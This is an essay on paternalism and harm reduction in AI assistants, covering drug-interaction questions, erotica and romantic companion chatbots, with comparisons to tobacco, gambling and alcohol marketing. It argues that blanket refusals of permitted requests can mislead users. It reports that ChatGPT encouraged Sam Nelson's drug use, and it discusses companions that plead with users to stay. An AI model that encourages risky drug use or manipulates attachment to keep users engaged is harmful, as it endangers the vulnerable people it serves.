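In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies with similar demands, including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Inside Investigator reports that they also threatened civil and criminal prosecution. None of these demands amounts to blanket refusal, for adults or minors. The attorneys general stressed the danger to children, but four of the six people whose deaths the Pennsylvania office lists were adults, the oldest aged 83. The list can't show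 how rare the harm is, because it leaves out everyone who used the same chatbots safely.

### Approval by a trusted assistant

People may take an assistant's willingness to help with a practice as a sign that it is normal and fairly safe. They know that the developer employs lawyers and safety staff, and they have seen the assistant refuse other things, so they may assume that someone has checked whatever it allows. Permission could therefore induce use even if every answer carried an accurate warning. In Nelson's case, ChatGPT went beyond permission and encouraged him.

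NCOSE applies this argument to adults. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, NCOSE (2025) asked the company to reverse the plan, and some of OpenAI's advisers also objected. Haley McNamara, NCOSE's executive director, said that feeling loved by an algorithm fosters dependency and "distorted expectations of real relationships". She cited research in which adults who use romantic or sexual AI tools report higher depression and lower life satisfaction. But depressed people may be more likely to seek out these tools, and the correlation doesn't show whether permission changes what people regard as normal.

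NCOSE also treats erotica and romance as one problem. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Amanda Askell of Anthropic says she worries more about romance than erotica because romance could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot.

Supporters of harm reduction can reply that an assistant may help with something and still call it dangerous, as doctors do when they counsel patients who take illegal drugs. Refusals can also mislead people. If an assistant refuses questions about cannabis and fentanyl in the same words, a user can't learn from it that fentanyl is far more likely to kill him, and he may stop taking its refusals seriously, as Hashemi says teenagers do with "no use" messages.

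Normalisation probably matters more when a practice is less familiar. Erotic fiction is very old, so one more source is unlikely to change many people's attitudes. Long-term romance with a chatbot is new, and the choices of a few large developers could do a lot to make it seem ordinary.

### Taking part in the harm

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in October 2025 that the company would not provide "simulated erotica" to anyone, even adults. Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, reports that he added, "Other companies will build that." So he did not expect Microsoft's refusal to keep erotic chatbots off the market. One can still defend his decision by arguing that a company is responsible for what it makes, whatever its rivals do. Sam Altman, responding to critics of OpenAI's plan, said his company was "not the elected moral police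 of the world".

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist named George in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a family to support and few prospects, and he can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory concerned only with results leaves out George's integrity, meaning his commitment to his deepest beliefs. *Claude's Constitution* similarly says that Claude should hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them readily would be out of character.

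Many people nevertheless find "if I don't, someone else will" persuasive. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants to imagine a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship. If the village has four carpenters but only two tailors, the tailor is harder to replace. Across three experiments, participants held contributors more responsible the harder they were to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg also describe an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money in a market trade than when deciding on their own. These experiments show how people assign and avoid responsibility, but not that they are right to do so. If ten chatbot companies each reason that the other nine would sell a harmful product anyway, all ten can sell it without feeling responsible.

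The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that we can be responsible for things we do not cause. In her example, two workers at a chemical plant must press separate buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion, and neither bothers. Neither could have prevented it alone, but both seem responsible. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse itself merely because a rival would have done the same harm.

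Sartorio's view is also awkward for a company that refuses. If the company can foresee that a man will take two drugs anyway and that a warning might save him, it may share responsibility for his death without having caused it. Askell and colleagues make the related point that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

Some philosophers accept the excuse when the replacement would do much more harm, but they attach conditions. A company that justifies selling erotic chatbots by saying its rivals are worse would have to actually be safer than those rivals, admit what is objectionable about the product, support rules that bind the whole industry, and help compensate the people it harms. It can hardly claim to sell them reluctantly if it keeps expanding the business.

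The charge of complicity fits some risky uses better than others. In law, an accomplice helps someone else commit a crime, and philosophers usually extend the idea to helping with any wrong. A man who takes two drugs at home may wrong nobody else, so it is unclear what wrong the assistant would be helping him commit. The developer supplies the companion and the erotic story itself, so any charge there would be that it does harm directly. *Claude's Constitution* treats direct harm as generally worse than helping someone else do harm, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. A companion that leaves a lonely woman more isolated is closer to the break-in, while explaining how two drugs interact is closer to teaching lockpicking. But the householder never agreed to the break-in, whereas the woman asked for the companion and may have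 understood the risk.

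## Paternalism and the choices of adults

The woman's consent matters only if adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument that they are. Mill held that society may use force or legal penalties against an adult only to protect other people, not for his own good, a rule now known as the *harm principle*. His neighbours may still advise him, argue with him or avoid him.

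### Mill's unsafe bridge

Mill applied the principle to a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this did not really infringe the man's liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others may warn him but may not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

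Mill treated the sale of poisons in a similar way. He thought the law could require a label saying that a drug is poisonous, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" it. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always add expense and sometimes stop people from getting the drug for legitimate uses. Sam Nelson's case is awkward for Mill's claim about buyers, because Nelson told ChatGPT that he did not want to hear about the dangers of mixing kratom and Xanax. The warning still fits Mill's reasoning, since a person who doesn't know about a risk can't judge whether to take it.

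Mill thought people should also be free to recommend whatever others are free to do. He hesitated only over advisers who profit, such as the keeper of a gambling house, and declined to say whether the law could punish the keeper while the gambler went free. But he thought liquor sellers' interest in drunkenness justified restrictions on them that would otherwise be wrong. A developer that earns more the longer people talk to a companion chatbot has a similar interest, so Mill's defence of the woman's choice does not automatically apply to the company.

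He also thought that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. When a person voluntarily chooses something and keeps doing it, that is evidence that he finds it at least bearable. A slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence that he finds slavery bearable. A companion chatbot is very far from slavery because the woman can delete it, but the same reasoning makes it important that she can.

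Critics usually object that Mill's arguments don't support so absolute a rule. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), found two arguments in Mill, one from the good results of leaving people alone and one from the value of free choice itself. The argument from results can establish only a presumption against interfering, because interference sometimes does more good than harm. Dworkin thought even the argument from free choice leaves room for some paternalism.

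### What makes an act paternalistic

Dworkin later set out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically toward another when:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented to it; and
3. the first person's only reason is a belief that it will benefit the other.

Dworkin concedes that the first condition is the hardest to define. He imagines a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. A refused user is in much the same position, since he has no legal claim to an answer. The word "only" in the third condition is also a problem, because a developer that refuses drug questions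 may want to avoid lawsuits as well as protect its users.

A law against offering AI romantic companions to adults would restrict the developer to protect the user. Dworkin calls this *impure* paternalism, and his example is a ban on manufacturing cigarettes. The manufacturer harms other people, but those people are customers who accepted the harm, so the ban still overrides a choice they made for themselves.

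### Feinberg and the voluntary choice

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defended a position close to Mill's but based it on each person's right to govern himself. He wrote that a life someone risks through his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else", in a passage Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He therefore ruled out state coercion even when a little of it would prevent someone from doing himself great harm, as *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains.

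Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not informed, competent and free. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides even choices that meet those conditions. In an early statement of his view, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he also allowed the state to intervene temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. For example, an officer may stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge long enough to ask whether he knows about its condition. If he knows and still wants to cross, the officer must let him.

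Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary. Arneson reports that Feinberg thought coercion, factual mistakes, strong emotion, bad reasoning and haste make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg therefore asked whether a choice was *voluntary enough*, and set the standard higher when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. A man who is tired and upset is capable of choosing a short story, but his state matters much more when he is deciding whether to take a second sedative.

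Later regret does not make a choice involuntary. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. If their choice is voluntary enough when they make it, a soft paternalist has no grounds to stop them.

Arneson's main objection is that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is "fanaticism". A seat-belt law takes very little freedom from a driver, while a theocracy that regulates nearly every decision takes almost all of it, yet Feinberg's principle rules out both as violations of the same right. Arneson thinks we should sometimes override the right when the interference is slight and the person would otherwise lose a great deal.

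### Nudges and bans

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a *nudge* as any feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive". For example, a cafeteria can put the healthy food at eye level, or an employer can enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein want to use nudges to help people choose better. They call this view *libertarian paternalism*, because people stay free to choose and the nudge is supposed to serve goals they already have. A companion app could nudge users by ending each session after an hour unless they ask to continue.

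Many critics object that nudges often exploit bad reasoning. The opt-out pension works because people tend to leave things as they are, and its success may strengthen that habit. Nudges can also work without anyone noticing them, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew about it. Sunstein also counts warnings as nudges, but these objections don't apply to a plain warning. It gives the man with two drugs a reason and leaves him to weigh it, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

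It would be paternalistic for an assistant to exaggerate how often a drug combination kills, even if the lie persuaded more people to avoid it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects such lies and calls flattery and paternalism "mirror images", since flattery deceives people to win their approval and paternalism deceives them to improve their outcomes. It allows the assistant to decide what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest clinician can.

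The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), thinks that nudges combine the faults of both alternatives, because they manipulate people and still leave them free to smoke. She would have the state ban cigarettes outright. She argues that we respect autonomy because we assume people are good at running their own lives, and that psychology and behavioural economics have shown they often are not. When she wrote, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked despite education campaigns and high prices, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

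Conly compares the smoker with a man who is about to drink antifreeze, believing it is a sports drink. Anyone would grab his arm, even if he had heard the warning and refused to believe it. Feinberg could agree, because the man is mistaken about what is in the glass. Conly replies that no clear line separates him from a smoker who knows the statistics but has never really taken them in. She would therefore drop the distinction between soft and hard paternalism and judge each measure by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

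In a review of Conly's book, Denbow (2014) objects that Conly blames individual irrationality and neglects the companies that take advantage of it. For example, restaurants increased their portions to raise profits, and banks pushed people into bad loans. A limit on portion sizes then seems to restrain restaurants more than diners, who can order a second portion. By the same reasoning, a rule against AI companions that plead with users to stay would restrain the developer and leave the woman free to have a companion.

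Conly's argument also supports a law better than it supports a developer's refusal. She wants elected governments to make these decisions, and says that no group gains a right to rule the rest because of weaknesses everyone shares. The staff of an AI company share those weaknesses, and their users didn't elect them. According to Denbow, Conly also requires that a measure be likely to work. A national ban would take cigarettes out of the shops, but the man still has both drugs if one assistant refuses to help him.

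### Whether a company's refusal is paternalism

Suppose a developer refuses to tell a man how his drugs interact, purely for his own good. Feinberg would probably not have called this paternalism, because he understood liberty as the absence of legal coercion, and nobody will punish the man for asking elsewhere. The developer also has its own freedoms. Mill allowed people to avoid those whose conduct they disliked, and thought trade worked best when sellers were free and buyers could go to someone else.

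On Seana Shiffrin's account, the refusal can still count as paternalistic. In a 2000 definition that Groll quotes in *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), she describes paternalism as substituting one's own judgement for another person's, about that person's interests or matters under that person's legitimate control, because one regards one's own judgement as better. An omission can be paternalistic in this sense, and Shiffrin adds that someone can act paternalistically while staying entirely within his rights.

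In Groll's example, Fatima's doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. Fatima has no right to the car, but many people would still call what Rob does paternalistic. Groll argues that it also wrongs her, because Rob acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to. Jonathan Parry of the London School of Economics defends a similar view in *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026). He says that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control how others use their property. In a 2024 talk with the same title, he concluded that others can't justify an act by a benefit the person has rejected.

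Withholding information is even closer to the developer's case. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, gives it as the simplest example of a paternalistic omission, when it is meant to benefit the person left uninformed.

On Shiffrin's account, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends largely on the company's reason for it. If a company declines to write erotica because it doesn't want to be in that business, it has made no judgement about whether the reader can run his own life. Shiffrin developed her account while defending courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A judge can refuse because she does not want to take part in exploitation, whatever she thinks of the weaker party's competence. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they keep some control over their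 chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. A company could decline to supply a companion chatbot on that ground without claiming to know better than the customer.

Shiffrin's account explains why a refusal can be insulting, but it is hard to use as a test of policy. Under it, two companies could refuse the man in identical words and only one of them would be acting paternalistically. A company accused of paternalism can also claim afterwards that it was thinking of its own responsibility.

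The man's freedom to go elsewhere is also worth less if a few companies control much of the information he can easily reach. Pattison and colleagues say that refusals matter more as people get more of their information through AI. If all the large developers adopted the same rule, he might still find a forum or a book, but he would have to work harder and might end up with worse information. Mill objected even to laws that only made goods difficult to obtain, because they restricted buyers. He was writing about the state, but a refusal shared by every large developer could restrict the man in much the same way.

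A dominant developer therefore has a stronger reason than a small one to answer the drug question. The man needs that answer to judge his own risk, and the reason applies much less to erotica or romance because nobody needs an explicit story for that purpose.

If a developer has its assistant refuse a request, a general rule may be less insulting than a judgment about the individual user. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma because they single nobody out. Similarly, a rule against discussing drug combinations with anyone implies nothing about the user who asks. He would have more reason to resent a refusal if the assistant answered his neighbour but refused him because his messages seemed unstable.

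### Three choices, and how voluntary they are

Feinberg's tests require an assistant's user to know the relevant facts, be competent to weigh them at the time, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

The man with the two drugs does not meet the first condition, because he is asking whether they are safe together. A bare refusal leaves him to choose without knowing the risk, so a soft paternalist has good reason to want the assistant to answer. Once he has taken something, his competence is also in doubt. Feinberg counted extreme drunkenness as temporary incompetence, and Mill's exception for delirium would cover a heavily sedated man. A request for another dose is then poor evidence of what he would want on reflection, and the harm could be fatal. A soft paternalist would let the assistant withhold the dose, explain the danger and urge him to get help, which is roughly what Nelson needed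 on his last night. Unlike the officer at the bridge, the assistant can't seize him, so it can help only if he listens.

The case of the woman who wants a chatbot as a partner is harder to assess. Loneliness does not make an adult incompetent. Davies observes in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that the case for interfering may rest on a mere hunch that someone can't be competent, and people may easily have that hunch about someone who wants a romance with a chatbot. She needs to know that the company can change or withdraw the companion, and that some users find it hard to stop. If she knows this and still wants the companion, her decision to start is voluntary enough.

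Her decision to stay a year later may be less so, because the companion has had that time to shape what she wants. If its makers designed it to exploit her attachment, she no longer meets the third condition. Her satisfaction can't settle the question. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites a large analysis of real conversations, which found that users sometimes gave higher ratings to "disempowering" exchanges, such as those where the model scripted a delicate personal message for them. Dependence alone also proves little, since people depend on their husbands and wives. A soft paternalist would want to know how the dependence arose and whether she could still leave.

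An adult who wants an explicit story easily meets all three conditions. He knows what such a story contains and can stop reading whenever he likes, and Feinberg's standard for him is low because he risks so little. Refusing him for his own good is hard paternalism. Some people would refuse because they think erotica corrupts his character, which Dworkin calls *moral paternalism*. Others think erotica is wrong or degrading whether or not it affects him. A law based on that belief would be *legal moralism*, and his consent would not rebut it.

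### Safeguards a soft paternalist can accept

An adult's consent can also be unsound only temporarily. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) treats vulnerability as arising from a person's situation, not as a stable trait. A man who asks for a week-long fasting plan on the night his marriage ends may no longer want it a few days later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who know they are prone to depression would agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide. This supports intervening during a crisis, but not refusing the person's request indefinitely.

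A soft paternalist can therefore accept any safeguard that informs a choice or checks whether it is voluntary. Warnings supply missing facts, and age checks identify people who may be too young to decide. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025), which discusses AI that handles brain data, describes a system that pauses when it detects confusion or pressure, then explains more clearly or asks a question. The categories in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) include two other useful responses: asking users what matters most to them and telling them the decision is theirs. However, *LLMs as Oracles* reports that language models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in missing details themselves.

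After the check, the user decides. A sample rule in *SIGMA* (2026) has the model make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice. By this standard, a daily limit on an AI companion is unobjectionable if the woman sets it or can lift it. If the company imposes it for her own good after she has understood the risks and objected, the limit is hard paternalism.

These checks can reduce users' privacy. An assistant can judge a user's competence better if it knows about his health and state of mind. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) strongly opposes giving AI companies people's mental health, criminal and financial details, partly because this threatens people's autonomy. A developer that tried hard to interfere only with involuntary choices might have to monitor its users very closely.

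### Where autonomy and harm reduction disagree

Defenders of autonomy and supporters of harm reduction both want the assistant to give the man an honest answer with a warning, but they can disagree about the woman. Suppose a developer permits romantic companions, many adults start using them as a result, and total harm rises even with good safeguards. A supporter of harm reduction would then have reason to narrow or withdraw the permission. A follower of Feinberg would keep it if the users had chosen voluntarily enough, because he thinks they had a right to risk the harm.

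Collins and Clifasefi count the alcohol tax among their leading examples of harm reduction, but Mill thought that a tax meant only to discourage drinking differed from prohibition only in degree, since it prohibits drink for anyone who can't afford the higher price. He accepted taxes on drink only because the state had to raise money somehow, and drink was something people could spare. He also opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, saying it treated working people as children. He would presumably have disliked a law that taxed companion chatbots just to discourage heavy use.

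A harm reducer is sometimes more permissive than a defender of autonomy. A severely addicted man's drug use may not be voluntary enough to meet Feinberg's standard, and a defender of autonomy then loses the main reason for leaving him alone. People who run needle exchanges never had to settle whether he is free to stop, because a clean needle protects him either way.

Harm reducers also have to decide what counts as harm. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a person's flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. The question hardly matters for the man with two drugs, because everyone agrees that an overdose is bad for him. But if the woman spends ten years with a chatbot and says she is happy, someone has to decide whether those years harmed her. A defender of autonomy would leave that decision to her.

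## How harm reduction can serve commercial growth

The company that sells the woman her companion is badly placed to judge whether those ten years harmed her, because it earned money from all of them. Critics of several industries argue more broadly that companies selling risky products adopt the language of harm reduction to protect or enlarge their market. The best evidence comes from tobacco, because lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette companies to release their internal documents.

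### Cigarettes that only looked safer

When research in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies responded with filters. Pollay and Dewhirst (2001), in *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields*, used industry documents to trace what followed. Cigarette advertising in selected media nearly tripled between 1952 and 1959, from about $55 million a year to $150 million, largely to promote filtered brands. But in 1958 congressional investigators found that some firms' filtered cigarettes delivered more tar and nicotine than their unfiltered ones. A Philip Morris analyst concluded in 1966 that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration".

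"Light" and low-tar brands came to dominate the market in the 1970s. Many had small filter holes that let in air and diluted the smoke when a machine tested the cigarette. But many smokers covered the holes with their fingers, inhaled more deeply or smoked more, which cancelled out any benefit, according to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* (2009). A US judge ruled in 2006 that the tobacco companies knew light cigarettes were no safer and had marketed them as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues". Leibowitz (2008) quotes the ruling in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Leibowitz* to explain why the Federal Trade Commission was withdrawing its guidance on the machine test. The companies had been implying that the government endorsed the results.

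Tobacco companies also worried about cigarettes that actually delivered less nicotine. R. J. Reynolds warned in 1969 that such products might wean smokers off the drug and lead to the "long term liquidation of the cigarette industry". In 1981, British American Tobacco (BAT) advised against designing a cigarette that stopped smokers from compensating for a low yield.

The companies also helped create the demand for low-tar brands. These brands' share of cigarette advertising rose from 7 per cent in 1972 to 45 per cent in 1977, and an internal Brown & Williamson document described their growth as "in part, a self-fulfilling prophecy". Worried smokers could switch to a light brand instead of quitting, and the "safer" cigarettes did as much harm as ordinary ones to those who would otherwise have quit.

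### Snus, vaping and nicotine pouches

Snus, a moist tobacco held in the mouth, is much less harmful than smoking. The European Union banned its sale in 1992, and Sweden later got an exemption. Since 2008 tobacco companies have lobbied to lift the ban, arguing that smokers could switch to snus. Peeters and Gilmore (2013), in *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe*, compared this argument with about 416 internal documents.

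BAT wrote in a 1981 briefing, "We have no wish to aid or hasten any decline in cigarette smoking." Its scientists had thought since at least 1971 that smokeless tobacco was probably less hazardous, but none of the four position papers that Peeters and Gilmore studied gave this as a reason to invest. The papers mentioned high profit margins, new limits on smoking in public and the falling number of new smokers. BAT considered selling Skoal Bandits, small tobacco pouches made by the American firm UST, and expected them to add to its profits without reducing cigarette profits. One proposed test market was Amsterdam, because of its "large youth and student population". BAT withdrew in 1985 after reports that the pouches contained high levels of nitrosamines, some of which cause cancer. UST went ahead in Britain and paid students to promote the pouches to other students.

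From 2002, the cigarette companies bought the major snus makers or formed joint ventures with them. Peeters and Gilmore think this was defensive, since snus is less likely to take customers from cigarettes if the same companies control both. They found direct references to the snus business in only 2 of 42 BAT investor presentations and 4 of 47 from Philip Morris International. Their evidence is strongest for BAT and UST in the 1970s and 1980s. They had few internal documents from after 2002, so they infer the recent motives mostly from what the companies bought and when, and from what they told investors.

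Tobacco companies took up the phrase "harm reduction" after the US Institute of Medicine published a report on the subject in 2001. GGTC (2025), an anti-tobacco advocacy group, says the phrase helped them regain access to health policymakers. It also says that companies market nicotine pouches for places where smoking is banned, which encourages people to use both pouches and cigarettes and weakens one of the pressures to quit.

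Vaping is a harder case for the critics, because trials show that e-cigarettes help some smokers stop. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* (2024) objects that most companies claimed to target only current or former smokers and ignored the more than 8 per cent of regular e-cigarette users who had never smoked. The same figure implies that roughly nine in ten regular users had smoked.

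### Responsible gambling

The gambling industry calls its version of harm reduction "responsible gambling". Many countries base their policies on the Reno Model, which gambling researchers proposed in 2004. The model relies largely on informed choice, so the operator provides information and the customer decides how much to bet, which is close to what a soft paternalist would want. *Much Ado About Nothing?*, a review of what staff at gambling venues do to reduce harm, found little evidence that their efforts work. Staff concentrate on customers who have visibly lost control. Critics of the model want operators to owe every player a legal duty of care.

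*The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power* accuses the model's academic supporters of helping to preserve the existing system. It borrows the economist Joseph Stiglitz's term "cognitive capture" for regulators who come to think as the industry does, which can happen without bribery or conspiracy. *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* (2025) defends the model on the grounds that it requires governments to legislate and operators to run proven programmes before anyone can expect customers to choose well. Its researchers posed as customers and found that most casinos did not meet their obligations. On this view, the fault lies with casinos that ignore the model. That is a fair defence of the model's designers, but a voluntary model still suits operators because they can praise it and then ignore it.

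Britain's best-known gambling slogan is "When the Fun Stops, Stop". van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) report in *When the Fun Stops, Stop* that the gambling industry created and funded the Senet Group, which ran the campaign and called itself a watchdog. When the group dissolved in 2020, the industry's main trade body took over. One person harmed by someone else's gambling, interviewed for *Affected others’ perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms*, said such slogans "put the blame back on you".

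Gambling companies would lose a lot of money if the campaigns worked. One study in the review *Gambling consumption and harm* found that problem gamblers were 2.8 per cent of the sample and accounted for 18.8 per cent of the spending. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* reports that about 2 per cent of people in Connecticut have a severe gambling addiction, and that they supply 12.4 per cent of lottery revenue and 51 per cent of sports-betting revenue. Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports a figure of 90 per cent for legal gambling in Massachusetts, but that includes people who are only at risk.

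However, heavy spending does not always indicate addiction. In the study with the 2.8 per cent figure, the top 4.2 per cent of spenders accounted for half of all spending, but only 29 per cent of them were problem gamblers.

### Drinking responsibly

Public health agencies and charities started the first "responsible drinking" campaigns in the early 1970s. Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017) point out in *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* that the alcohol industry now runs more and more of them. The industry's critics suspect that these campaigns are meant to prevent regulation or even increase sales.

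*The illusion of righteousness* (2013) reports that the brewer SABMiller claimed to have invested $875 million in responsible-drinking programmes, and AB InBev more than $300 million. The companies blamed a "higher risk group" of misusers and proposed to educate them instead of supporting restrictions that would lower demand overall.

When nobody defines responsible drinking, almost any drinking can count as responsible. In Uganda, *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* (2024) found an industry account on X describing responsible drinking as "largely a subjective matter". Industry-backed warnings also tend to be easy to miss. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* (2022) notes that only a third of Australian alcohol products carried one, usually on the back and covering less than 5 per cent of the label.

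Some of the industry's advice is sound. *Food as harm reduction during a drinking session* (2022) quotes Drinkaware, a British charity with industry funding, which tells people to eat before they drink because food slows the absorption of alcohol. A drug worker might give the same advice. But Drinkaware also says that eating helps you stay "in control", and industry-funded sites tend to blame the bad effects of drinking on the drinker's lack of knowledge or judgement.

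### How a safer product can increase total harm

The formula from MacCoun and Reuter explains why a company might welcome one kind of harm reduction and resist another. A seller's revenue has almost the same structure as total harm:

revenue = revenue per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

A company can make each use of its product safer without losing sales, but it loses sales if people use the product less or fewer people use it.

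A company usually begins with something true, such as an accurate warning or the fact that a pouch is safer than a cigarette. It can then say that its customers have the facts and a safer option, and that any remaining harm comes from their own choices. Research can reinforce this argument. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) reports that the Foundation, which a tobacco company funded, asked smokers whether they smoked after meals or with coffee but left out external causes such as advertising. Meanwhile, the product's safer image attracts people who would have stayed away and keeps people who would have quit.

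The industry's good works also give governments a reason to delay regulation. In the 1980s, while UST was paying its students, the British government insisted that tobacco companies could be trusted to act responsibly. In 1998, Philip Morris began funding programmes to help young people stop smoking. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) traces the company's interest to the threat of regulation. Harm reduction can also divide a company's opponents. *Heated tobacco products* (2018) argues that it has split anti-smoking campaigners, some of whom think the safer products deserve a chance.

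Arguments about paternalism can serve the same purpose. In the late 1980s, two British members of Parliament lobbied ministers against a ban on Skoal Bandits. They later said they did so because people should make their own decisions without state interference. Peeters and Gilmore recount that a parliamentary inquiry found both had accepted undeclared hospitality from UST, a tobacco company. The company's interest in Mill's argument doesn't weaken it, but listeners would want to know who paid for the members' trips.

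### A needle exchange does not sell heroin

The strongest reason to distrust harm reduction by a seller is that the original harm reducers sold nothing. Sircar, Fleming and Bialous point out in *Does a human rights-based approach to harm reduction support commercialized harm reduction?* (2022) that nobody tried to reduce the damage from heroin by offering a "less harmful heroin" in the same shop. Clinics prescribed methadone under close supervision, with medical and social support, and gained nothing if a patient went back to heroin. The tobacco industry sells both cigarettes and the alternatives, to smokers and non-smokers, and leaves customers to choose. Losing every client because they had all stopped injecting would exceed a needle exchange's goals, but losing every customer would put a company out of business.

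A seller can still practise harm reduction. The Edmonton liquor board opened a shop early to sell alcohol to severely dependent drinkers. Its policy was defensible because those drinkers were already drinking shoe polish, which is much more dangerous, and because the board did not set out to find new drinkers.

An AI developer resembles the needle exchange less than the liquor board did. It makes the companion, sells access to it, decides how affectionate it will be and can record how people use it. Cigarette companies had to hire researchers to find out how people smoked. An online casino knows exactly what each customer spends, but *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* explains that account data contain no unambiguous sign of who has a gambling problem. A chatbot company may have a record of the customer saying he can't stop. It is therefore better placed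 to protect or exploit him than any tobacco company was.

The drug question is different because the developer doesn't sell the man his drugs, so its answer is much more like a clean needle. But the developer does sell the conversation, and if it has tuned the assistant to keep people talking, the assistant may go on to encourage his drug use, as ChatGPT did with Sam Nelson.

### Four questions to ask of an AI company

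An AI company that charges a flat monthly subscription has less reason to want heavy use than a casino does. It collects the same fee from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who chats for ten hours, and the second person costs far more in computing. But a person who is attached to a chatbot may be slower to cancel, and advertising earns more the longer people stay. The technology columnist Mike Elgan makes these points about OpenAI in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), and adds that someone in love with a chatbot won't switch to a rival. He concludes that attachment is profitable, but he gives no figures for how much attached users pay. A company could show whether its heaviest users supply its revenue by publishing revenue by level of use and dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI published a definition of unhealthy attachment and an estimate of how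 many users show it, which is some of what it would need.

Peeters and Gilmore said that if tobacco companies really wanted smokers to switch, they would have detailed plans and targets for selling fewer cigarettes. By 2013 the two researchers had seen no such plans or targets. An AI company could set a similar target for reducing the hours that users who show signs of dependence spend with it for companionship.

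OpenAI's record on this is mixed. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a noticeably cooler tone, then partly restored the previous model within 24 hours because users protested. The centre thinks friendliness increases engagement and revenue, much as it does on social media. OpenAI had been willing, briefly, to make its product less engaging. A defender of autonomy could approve of the reversal, since the protesters were adults asking for something they liked.

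In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that blocks romantic and sexual chats and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. A company can protect children from something and still think adults are entitled to it, so Elgan goes too far in calling this an admission of guilt because OpenAI left those features on for adults. But OpenAI can no longer say that it doesn't know how to turn them off. Some companies give up this kind of business. Becher (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* that the chatbot company Pandorabots avoids sexualised bots, although its chief executive estimates that about 30 per cent of people's interactions with chatbots become romantic or sexual.

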